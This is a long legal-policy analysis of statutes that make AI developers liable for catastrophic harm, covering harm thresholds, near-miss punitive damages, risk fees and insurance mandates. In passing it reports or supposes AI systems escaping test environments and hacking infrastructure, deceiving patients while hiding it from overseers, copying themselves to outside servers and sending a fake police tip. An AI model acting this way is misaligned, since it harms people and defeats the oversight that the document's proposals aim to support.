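Under the twelve-month rule, a family whose relative dies in January may have no claim under the Act until the hundredth death in November. In the meantime, the family might settle a negligence claim for a small sum and promise not to sue again. It might also lose a negligence case, after which a court could refuse to hear a second suit about the same death.

The Act overrides contract terms that limit liability, and the family could argue that this covers its settlement. If that argument succeeded, developers would have little reason to settle early. A fairer rule would let the family sue once the threshold is reached, but reduce its damages by whatever it had already received. The statute should also say that losing an earlier negligence case doesn't bar the new claim. The time limit for suing should start no earlier than the day the threshold is reached.

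A court would probably let a single victim sue, because the Act allows people to sue "individually or as a member of a class". But the Act isn't clear on this. It gives a claim to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", and no single person suffers 100 deaths, so a developer could argue that only a group of victims that reaches the threshold together may sue.

The Act is less clear about which losses the developer is liable for. Suppose an explosion kills 120 people, injures 300 and destroys $200 million worth of homes, and only the deaths reach their threshold. The Act makes the developer liable for "all catastrophic harm", which could mean all the harm the explosion caused or only the deaths, so it is unclear whether the developer is strictly liable to the homeowners. A drafter should state that once an event qualifies, anyone may recover for any death, injury or property damage it caused.

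### "Significant disruption"

The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a federal statute, which covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. The Act adds "any model or asset" whose disruption would have such an effect on the state. "Model" is probably a mistake for "system", since the federal definition uses that word.

Neither definition sets a minimum duration for a disruption or a minimum number of people affected. A court could find a 20-minute power grid failure significant even if nobody was hurt, while a disaster that killed 99 people but caused no disruption would fall outside the Act. The civil penalty makes this worse because its usual limit of $5 million per violation does not apply to infrastructure cases, the vaguest category.

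The definition would be hard to apply to some real breaches. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment in July 2026 and hacked part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face could argue that much of the AI industry depends on its platform, and OpenAI could reply that the country would function well without it.

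A legislature could replace "significant disruption" with something measurable, such as the loss of power, water, hospital care or emergency services for at least 50,000 people for at least 12 hours. It should also decide whether shops can recover the sales they lose in a blackout. Tort law usually bars such claims when the shop suffers no physical damage, and allowing them could multiply the developer's liability.

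### Limiting the type of harm instead

A statute could remove this cliff by making developers liable only for the part of the harm above the threshold. In the earlier example, the developer would owe $100 million for the $1.1 billion harm. But this would also remove nearly all of the developer's incentive to prevent the harm, because its expected liability would fall from $5.5 million a year to $500,000.

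A presumption of negligence for smaller harms would work better. The Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2024 for less capable models, but a drafter could apply it to less severe harms instead. If fewer than 100 people died, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Victims would no longer need to find the evidence inside the company, but a careful developer would still pay nothing.

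The simplest way to avoid the cliff is to limit the statute to certain types of harm and cover those from the first injury. Mackenzie Arnold recommended to senators that AI developers and some deployers be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking, which Graham reported on, is also limited by type of harm.

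If both risks in the $23.5 million example were attacks on power grids, Arnold's rule would charge the developer for all of it. Courts and insurers could also learn from small attacks before a large one happened. The booking site would be exempt because cancelling a hotel room isn't on the list. This approach still needs a clear definition of critical infrastructure, and it would miss any kind of catastrophe the drafters failed to list.

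A statute could therefore combine a list of harms with a size threshold for all others. SB 53's list is a reasonable start. It covers expert-level help with those weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and certain other crimes, and models that evade human control. A liability statute could use these categories without SB 53's minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion, so a developer whose agent hacked a small clinic would be strictly liable to the clinic. Harm outside the list would qualify only if deaths or injuries with a common cause, or the property damage that accompanied them, reached the ARCH Act's numbers. Unlisted harm just below those numbers would still not qualify.

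## Making developers pay for near misses

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent small harms, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because no court could collect the damages. Weil proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, when a model causes a near miss, meaning a limited harm that shows a much larger one could easily have happened. The developer would pay for the victim's loss and also pay punitive damages for the larger harm it risked.

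*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces patients into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The company was lucky that the system did nothing worse. Suppose a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was $2 billion, so each of the 100 patients would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

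### Weil's formula

The proposal extends an argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. If a company has to pay for only one in every hundred harms it causes, the damages in that case should be a hundred times the harm. Weil applies the same reasoning to harms so large that nobody could collect for them. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the punitive damages for one plaintiff as:

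S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total expected harm from the model that is small enough for the developer to pay for.
- EP is an elasticity: how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the first halves the second, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts the second by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.
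- EA is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, so N is $10 million a year. Related near misses have a yearly chance of 1% and cost the victim $20 million, so CT is $200,000 a year. If near misses are the only payable harm, EP equals EA, and the formula gives punitive damages of $10 million × ($20 million / $200,000), or $1 billion, which is 50 times the victim's loss. The developer has a 1% chance of paying this each year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

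A drafter has to be careful with CT, because Weil defines it as expected harm but also suggests that a jury could estimate it by adding up the harm the system actually did. In the example, that method would make CT $20 million and the award $10 million, a hundredth of the right amount. The clinical trial example has a similar problem, because its $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, the company's expected payment was $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

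Weighting by elasticity puts more of the charge on the failures that have most in common with a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's agents break into other companies' computers and also make billing mistakes, and the two cause equal expected losses. The elasticity is 1 for precautions against break-ins and 0.2 for precautions against billing mistakes, so the average is 0.6. An award that would be $60 million without the weighting becomes $100 million for a break-in and $20 million for a billing mistake.

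However, dividing by the average makes the awards add up to N even if the small harms all have little to do with the catastrophe. A statute should therefore require a minimum overlap before the charge applies.

### Malice, caps and the Constitution

Most states allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Victims who struggle to prove that a developer was negligent have little chance of proving malice or recklessness. A statute can drop the requirement. Courts could drop it too, but Weil says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that they probably won't, since they never followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice either.

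A statute can also lift a state's cap on punitive damages, which in Virginia is $350,000, a tiny fraction of $1 billion. But a statute can't override the state's constitution, and Nebraska's courts interpret that state's constitution as forbidding punitive damages.

Neither a state nor Congress can change the limits that the Supreme Court has drawn from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process, and that the limit may be as low as one to one where compensation is already substantial. At nine to one, the victim in the example could collect $180 million in punitive damages, not $1 billion.

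Even a nine-to-one award would help. It would raise the developer's expected payments for near misses from $200,000 a year, with compensation alone, to $2 million, though the near misses and the catastrophe together cause $10.2 million of expected harm.

In *State Farm*, the Court also reserved punitive damages for conduct so reprehensible that compensation isn't a sufficient sanction. A developer that is liable despite taking reasonable care can argue that it did nothing reprehensible. That argument may be a bigger problem for Weil's proposal than the ratio.

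Weil wrote in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealised risks, but *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) comes fairly close. TXO, an oil and gas company, had brought a bogus legal claim to push down the royalties it owed. The victim lost only $19,000, but the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. The lead opinion borrowed the example of a man who fires into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury can award much more than $10 in punitive damages against him. But the gunman is reckless and TXO acted in bad faith, so neither example helps much against a careful developer.

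*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that juries may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff. A jury may treat the danger to them as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was, but it can't add their expected losses, which make up almost all of N, to the award.

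Weil suggested to Filan that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's due process concern by putting companies on notice. A statute would give notice, but notice doesn't address the objection in *Williams* to punishing a defendant for injuries to people who aren't in court.

A drafter may do better with a fixed statutory charge than with punitive damages. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld penalties under an Arkansas statute that gave $75 to each of two passengers whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. The Court asked only whether the penalty was wholly out of proportion to the offence, and some federal appeals courts still apply this looser test to damages within a range set by statute. That test might protect a fixed charge of, say, $500 million for a near miss involving a highly dangerous model. But a court could treat such a large sum as punitive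 damages, especially if a jury calculated it.

### Suppressing the warning signs

A developer charged for near misses can save money by making its models safer, or by preventing the near misses without reducing the larger risk. In the clinical trial example, a filter might block dishonest messages to patients but leave the system just as likely to deceive people in other ways. Weil acknowledges this problem and thinks it makes the weight on elasticity very important.

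The formula also discourages suppression by raising the award per near miss as near misses become rarer. The table continues the $1 billion example and compares the formula with a fixed award.

| Developer's choice | Yearly chance of a near miss | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected yearly payment, fixed $1 billion award | Expected yearly payment, Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
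| Safeguard that halves both risks | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Filter that halves only near misses | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Filter that eliminates near misses | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under the formula, halving the near misses saves the developer nothing in punitive damages, because the award for each one rises to $2 billion. Under a fixed award, the filter saves the developer as much as the real safeguard does. A fixed award would be easier to defend in court, but it therefore gives developers worse incentives.

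The formula breaks down if the filter is very effective. If the chance of a near miss falls to 1 in 10,000, a developer should pay $100 billion for each one, which few could afford. If near misses disappear, the developer pays nothing, as the last row shows and Weil accepts. The jury would also have to work out that the filter made near misses rarer without making the model safer, which the developer would deny.

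Developers could also hide near misses or pay the victims to keep quiet, so a near-miss charge should come with a duty to report incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation. This protection matters more if the statute charges for near misses, because a developer might save $1 billion by concealing one.

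### Catastrophes that come without a near miss

Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil replied that a dangerous system might be short-sighted enough to reveal itself, or might try to gain power and fail. For example, it might scam people online to build up resources before its operators shut it down. He added that the incentive works even if no near miss happens, as long as the developer expects that one would probably come before a catastrophe.

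This argument is fairly convincing for agents that hack other companies' systems, since small break-ins will probably come before large ones. It is much less convincing for a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, because the first sign of trouble could be the outbreak. Weil doubts that catastrophes without near misses are likely, but concedes that addressing them would require other policies.

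Some warning signs also harm nobody. Stanciuc reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. If nobody suffered a loss from a tip like that, nobody could sue, and punitive damages under Weil's formula would be zero however worrying the incident was.

### Asking a jury for the odds

To estimate N, Weil would have experts list the pathways by which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each pathway, they would test how likely the model is to have the necessary abilities and, if it has them, how likely it is to use them in that way. If the first probability is 2% and the second is 0.05%, the chance of a catastrophe through that pathway is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from each pathway gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some.

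The experts will disagree, probably by a lot. If their estimates in the $1 billion example ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the award could be between $100 million and $10 billion.

Weil has two good replies. The first is that regulators also have to estimate the risk to decide how strict a safety rule should be. The second is that regulators must do this before anything has gone wrong, while a jury hears the case after a particular model has failed in a particular way, with experts from both sides to explain what that failure reveals. But the jury must not infer that the developer took a huge risk just because something went wrong. Weil wants experts to use the accident to choose which pathways to test, while basing their estimates on what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. Jurors would find it hard to use the accident to identify the pathways without also letting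 it raise their estimate of the risk.

He also argues that errors don't matter much if juries are right on average. This is true only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, the developer can pay at most $1.2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $1.8 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer pays $200 million in one case and $1.2 billion in the other, an average of $700 million. Constitutional limits would have the same effect, because judges would cut the high awards and leave the low ones alone.

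The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. A fixed formula would set higher punitive damages the more items an incident matched. Weil finds this formula arbitrary and points out that many of the items aren't simple yes-or-no questions. But he agrees that a legislature could write a formula into a statute and require juries to follow it. As a practical compromise, a government agency could publish a range of risk estimates for each hazard level, and the jury could choose a figure within it.

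### Who pays and who collects

Courts in New York and California don't let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. That rule makes sense for malicious conduct, but much less sense for a charge that applies without fault and exists to put a price on risk. Without insurance, a developer with $300 million would pay less than a third of a $1 billion award. The statute should therefore let developers insure against the charge.

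The statute also has to specify who receives the punitive damages. Paying all of them to victims would give someone with a $20 million loss another $1 billion. In the clinical trial example, some people might join a badly run trial in the hope of a $20 million award. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

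Sending punitive damages to a fund lets the victim and the developer both gain by settling at the fund's expense. Suppose the victim keeps 10% of the punitive damages and the fund gets the rest. At trial, the victim would collect $120 million and the developer would pay $1.02 billion. If they settled for $200 million, both would be better off, but the fund would get nothing and the developer would pay less than a fifth of what it should. The attorney general should therefore collect the fund's share separately, whether or not the victim settles.

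### A specimen clause

The Rhode Island bills, New York's A 8833 and the ARCH Act contain no near-miss clause. The ARCH Act's severity threshold would also exclude almost all near misses. Stanciuc and Wu describe Trahan's CLAIM Act as covering harm that agents have caused, and neither mentions a near-miss clause.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) includes the Responsible AI Act, a model federal bill that combines "civil liability reform" with development permits that depend on independent audits. The short description of the bill doesn't mention near misses. Its permit system would make a near-miss charge easier to apply, because the audits would record what the developer knew about the risk.

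A near-miss clause could read:

1. A developer that is liable under this Act for harm from a covered model must also pay a near-miss charge if the same failure or misuse could have caused uninsurable harm, and if precautions against the actual harm would also have substantially reduced that risk. The claimant need not prove malice, recklessness or negligence.
2. The charge equals the uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected from the model at release, multiplied by the victim's loss and divided by all the payable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected from the model over the same period. The court shall raise or lower the charge if precautions against this harm reduce the uninsurable risk by more or less than precautions against the model's other harms.
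3. "Uninsurable harm" means the part of any loss above $10 billion, or above any higher amount that the developer proves it could have paid. "Payable harm" means any loss that does not exceed that amount.
4. If the developer did not complete the safety tests listed by [agency] before release, the court shall accept the claimant's estimates unless the developer disproves them.
5. The victim receives 10% of the charge. The attorney general shall collect the rest for [AI safety fund], and a settlement between the victim and the developer does not affect that share.
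6. A developer may insure against the charge.
7. If the Constitution does not permit the full charge, the court shall award the largest amount it permits.

The charge depends heavily on the figure in paragraph 3. Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although his article set the limit of what is insurable at $1 trillion. With a $10 billion limit, the charge in the example is $990 million, or $900 million if the developer proves that it could have paid $100 billion. With a $1 trillion limit, the charge would be zero, because the catastrophe would count as insurable.

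Paragraph 4 removes the advantage a developer might gain by not testing its model and then claiming it knew of no risk. Paragraph 7 could cost the fund most of its money if courts treat the charge as punitive damages and limit it to a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. A legislature may therefore want a second way to charge for the risk.

### Fines and risk fees

A fine paid to the state doesn't require a victim, so it could apply to an incident like the fake police tip. A Senate discussion draft would fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part in mandatory federal evaluations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The fine would give developers a strong reason to take part, and the evaluations could supply the risk estimates that a jury needs. But developers can avoid the fine by taking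 part, so it gives them no reason to reduce the risks that the evaluations find.

The state could instead fine developers for the near misses themselves. *State Farm*'s ratio wouldn't apply, but the Constitution forbids excessive fines. A court might find a $1 billion fine grossly disproportionate for a developer that took reasonable care. The same rule might limit the attorney general's share in the specimen clause.

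The other substitute is a risk fee, a yearly payment equal to the uninsurable harm that each developer's models are expected to cause, which is $10 million in the example. The fee would apply even if a catastrophe came without warning, and a filter that only suppressed near misses wouldn't reduce it. A startup could also pay $10 million much more easily than $1 billion.

Weil objects that nobody can measure the risk well enough in advance. A fee based on model size, for example, would be the same for a careful developer as for a careless one. A near-miss charge requires a risk estimate only for models that have already failed, and the court can see the developer's internal records. Basing the fee on hazard tests would partly answer this objection, since a developer could lower its fee by making its model less dangerous, but the fee would still be a crude measure of risk.

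A statute could combine an annual fee with a charge for near misses, provided the developer doesn't pay twice for the same risk. To prevent that, the statute should subtract the fee from the expected annual uninsurable harm before calculating the charge. Suppose that harm is $10 million a year and the charge without a fee would be $1 billion per near miss. A $4 million annual fee leaves $6 million a year to recover through the charge, so each near miss costs $600 million and the developer expects to pay $10 million a year in total. If the statute instead subtracted the $4 million in past fees from the $1 billion charge, the developer would expect to pay about $14 million a year for the same $10 million risk.

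## Requiring insurance or other proof of ability to pay

A developer with $300 million can't pay a $1 billion near-miss charge, and one with $2 billion can't pay for $10 billion of harm. An insurance mandate requires the developer to show, before it does something dangerous, that someone will be able to pay. Massachusetts adopted such a mandate for car liability in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS.

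Requiring insurance gives victims a source of money besides the developer. The insurer loses money if the developer causes harm, so it has a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and to charge more if that work is poor.

The Rhode Island bills, New York's A 8833 and the ARCH Act don't require developers to carry insurance or otherwise prove they can pay. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its summary of the ARCH Act that a single failure could do more damage than any "insurer can absorb". That may be true of the worst cases, but it is a poor reason not to require cover for the first few billion dollars of damage. Wu describes Trahan's CLAIM Act as changing who can sue developers, which by itself wouldn't ensure that a developer could pay.

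In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommended requiring insurance for some uses of AI, alongside strict liability for some harms. They would also accept other proof that a developer could pay. Weil and two co-authors were affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI. Three others worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab, and insurers would gain from a mandate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance, like that for nuclear power.

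An insurance mandate doesn't replace liability. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that if developers aren't liable for the harm they cause, premiums will no longer reflect the risk. Suppose a model causes $100 million of expected harm a year, but a safe harbour means its developer would have to pay in only one case in twenty. The insurer would expect to pay $5 million a year and would have little reason to care about the other $95 million. As introduced, Illinois's SB 3444 would have this effect on critical harms.

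### What the insurer has to see

The precaution in the earlier example costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose a mandate requires the developer to buy $10 billion of coverage at a premium equal to the loss the insurer expects. The table shows how much the precaution saves the developer each year.

| Developer | No insurance | Insurer can see the precaution | Insurer can't see it |
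|---|---|---|---|
| Has $2 billion to lose | $10 million, so it skips the precaution | $50 million, so it takes it | Nothing, so it skips it |
| Has $20 billion to lose | $50 million, so it takes it | $50 million, so it takes it | Nothing, so it skips it |

If the insurer can observe the developer's care, the mandate corrects the poorer firm's incentives and doesn't change the richer firm's. If it can't, the mandate makes the richer firm less careful than it would be without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. Even then, the mandate helps in the poorer firm's case, because victims would receive $10 billion instead of $2 billion, and the premium might make the firm reconsider whether its model is worth releasing.

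A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, can restore the richer firm's incentive to take care. If the firm pays the first $6 billion of any loss, halving the risk saves it $30 million a year, which is just enough to cover the precaution. The poorer firm doesn't have $6 billion, so how careful it is depends on the insurer's inspections.

Inspection is the weakest part of AI insurance today. CSIS reports that underwriters can't independently verify how a customer uses AI. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market found that most of their answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little data on the subject. A mandate should therefore give the insurer a right to see test results, incident reports and security audits, and to send in its own experts. Inspecting five frontier developers should be easier than inspecting thousands of businesses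 that use their models, although the developers will worry about leaks.

### When insurers make an industry safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) is the most thorough treatment of the question. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and his employer did not fund it.

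His model starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. Coverage makes the firm less careful, and this moral hazard grows with the policy limit. The insurer counteracts it by inspecting the firm, setting conditions, adjusting premiums or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. That is possible only if something was making the firm too careless before it was insured, since otherwise the insurer would have nothing to correct.

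Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI besides inability to pay:

- Developers are racing for market share.
- Safety research is expensive up front, and rivals can copy the results.
- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but that company would bear only part of the loss.
- Young companies tend to have overconfident founders who have never seen a disaster.

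He adds that managers usually hold a post for only a few years, so a rare catastrophe will probably happen under a different manager. With insurance, the company pays for that risk every year through its premiums.

He thinks insurers could do the most good where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders. Customers who find a product dangerous can buy another one, which already gives the seller some reason to make it safe, but outsiders have no such influence. Harms to outsiders are also the ones that a strict liability statute is most likely to cover.

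Whether insurers realise this potential depends on the kind of risk, the policyholder, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers that compete hard may underprice the risk to win business. Insurers have also sometimes helped clients avoid liability instead of preventing harm. Trout thinks no-fault rules make this harder because they leave less to dispute. His preferred mandate would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), which would cover a few large developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude.

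A sole insurer can't lose business to a less demanding rival, and it keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. But a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers could quote a new competitor a premium it couldn't afford. The statute would have to guarantee developers access to coverage at a price that reflects their risk, with a right to appeal to the state insurance regulator.

History gives some support to the idea. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of American fire law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. The best evidence on a mandate itself comes from Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas, which Trout cites. When Texas began to require oil and gas producers to hold bonds or similar cover,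 small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. An AI mandate would have a similar aim, although regulators already understood how oil wells leak.

Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS says this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security. The risks of frontier AI are more like hacking than fire, because the threat changes every year and insurers can't learn much from old claims. Trout argues persuasively about where insurers could help, but he doesn't try to measure how much they would.

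### What developers can buy today

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their coverage. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. State insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of these requests by April, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they file for, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so.

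A few specialists, including Munich Re, Armilla and Trout's employer, sell policies written for AI. Their maximum limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. When Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, it agreed to pay from its own funds.

Trout estimates that any company could buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, even by combining several policies in a mature market. American property and casualty insurers hold around $1.1 trillion of surplus, but that surplus also backs their policies on every house, car and factory they insure.

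| Cover | Limit | Share of a $1 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $50 million | 5% | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 30% | 0.3% |
| Trout's ceiling for any company | $20 billion | All of it | 20% |

Insurers offer so little partly because insurance works by pooling mostly unrelated losses, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. They also don't know what a typical loss would be. CSIS lists cases in which AI produced false content, and the amounts ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $110 million, claimed from Google in a defamation case.

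### Whether the richest developers need a mandate

Trout compared developers' finances in 2025 with a $20 billion liability. He thought it extremely unlikely that this liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers owned mainly algorithms, a brand and the knowledge of staff who could leave. He thought most of these developers would fail, though Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money.

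Anthropic has since become far more valuable. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $100 billion judgment would be less than 6% of that. But market value reflects what investors expect from future profits, not cash the company holds. A disaster that led to such a judgment would also frighten away customers and might lead the government to shut the model down.

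If the business lost 90% of its value, it would be worth $175 billion before any damages. It could still pay $100 billion by selling new shares, although the buyers would end up with 57% of the company. After a 95% fall, the business would be worth $87.5 billion and couldn't pay the full $100 billion. If the harm were $1 trillion, a 43% fall would be enough to make the company insolvent.

The same arithmetic supports an argument against a mandate. A company that would lose more than $1.5 trillion of market value in a disaster already has a very strong reason to avoid one, and an insurance premium would add little. But the threat of that loss doesn't deter disasters that nobody would trace to the company without a lawsuit, and it doesn't influence managers who expect to have left by then. The shareholders' loss also doesn't compensate the victims.

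A rich developer should therefore be able to satisfy most of the mandate with its own money, provided the money wouldn't disappear in the same disaster. Government bonds held in a trust would count, but the developer's shares, models and data centres wouldn't. The statute could still require a modest outside policy above a large deductible, such as cover for losses between $6 billion and $7 billion. The developer would remain careful because it would pay the first $6 billion, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect it because $1 billion of the insurer's money would be at stake.

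### Choosing when the duty begins

A legislature could require proof of ability to pay before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it. Release is the simplest point to choose because everybody can see it. But requiring proof only at release would be too late for some of the accidents that worry people most, such as Trout's example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits crimes from there. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

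Requiring the full amount before training has the opposite problem. Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, so the insurer can examine only the developer's security, staff and earlier models.

The required cover could rise in stages. A developer might need $300 million before a training run above the compute threshold, $1 billion before it lets a model with listed hazardous capabilities act on its own inside the company, and $10 billion before it releases that model. The second stage needs a clear test, because "internal use" could include an engineer asking the model one question. A workable trigger would be giving the model internet access or letting it run code without approval.

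### Setting the amount

If the mandate accompanies the ARCH Act, $300 million is far too little to require for release. A property claim under the Act must involve more than $1 billion of damage, so $300 million would pay less than a third of the smallest qualifying loss.

But a legislature that required $10 billion of ordinary insurance now would be asking for over 30 times OpenAI's reported cover. No developer could meet that requirement, so it would amount to a ban. Insurers' refusal to cover a model is a poor reason to ban it, though some people would consider it sufficient. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", so their refusal reflects missing data more than the danger of any particular model.

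The statute could initially require about as much coverage as insurers now sell and raise the required amount on dates set in advance, which would give insurers a reason to build capacity. Developers could make up any shortfall in insurance with other proof of ability to pay, and a government backstop could cover losses above the private limit.

The cost will still fall hardest on startups. Trout's rough estimate of the insurance market assumes that premiums average 2% to 3% of the cover. At that rate, $1 billion of cover would cost $20 million to $30 million a year, or 20% to 30% of what a startup with a $100 million training budget spends on training. Insurers would surely charge more for a new catastrophic risk. This burden is partly intended, because startups are also the developers least able to pay their victims. Scaling the required cover to the model's hazard level, and never to the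 developer's wealth, would spare developers this expense if their models can't do much damage.

The statute should also require a separate coverage limit for claims under the Act, and legal fees shouldn't reduce that limit. Otherwise, a developer could use up its coverage on a copyright settlement and have nothing left for a later disaster. Policies tend to cap payment for a single error far below their total limit, so the required amount should apply to each event.

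### Deciding what counts as proof

| Form of proof | Who pays the victims | Who else has a reason to watch the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | The insurer | The insurer | Exclusions, and limits that are too low |
| Surety bond | The bond company, which then bills the developer | The bond company, mainly as a creditor | Startups must put up collateral |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which then bills the developer | The bank, mainly as a creditor | Startups must put up collateral |
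| Parent guarantee | The parent company | Nobody outside the group | The parent may fail in the same disaster |
| Captive insurer | An insurer that the developer owns | Nobody outside the group, unless it buys reinsurance | The developer is insuring itself |
| Industry mutual | A fund that several developers own | The other developers | It may exclude new rivals, and one flaw could hit several members |
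| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who lose their money if a specified event happens | The investors, before they buy | It may not pay if the disaster doesn't fit the definition |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captive insurers. A captive can be useful if it holds real reserves, but its parent can also fund it with mere promises to pay. Trout would not allow pure captives to satisfy the mandate. A drafter could reach a similar result by counting toward the mandate only the captive's safe assets and the risk it has passed to independent reinsurers.

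A mutual could make the mandate much cheaper. The $5 billion minimum capital rule in the earlier subsidiary example would cost each developer $400 million a year. If four developers shared one $5 billion fund, each would pay $100 million a year. The fund would fall short only if two disasters happened before the members could refill it. That is unlikely if accidents are independent, but more likely if all four developers use the same flawed training method.

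AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the risks that ordinary insurance can't cover. Investors put up the money at the start, so it is available even if every insurer is in financial trouble. The developer pays them interest, and they lose their capital if the disaster specified in the bond happens. A bond that pays when 100 people die would suit the ARCH Act better than one that pays after a "significant disruption", because investors would dispute what that phrase means.

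Economic theory doesn't settle whether drafters should prefer insurance or a requirement to hold assets. Trout notes that assets may work better if the firm mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance if the firm mostly controls how bad the accident will be. A frontier developer controls both to some extent, which is a reason to permit a mix of assets and insurance.

### Making sure the policy pays

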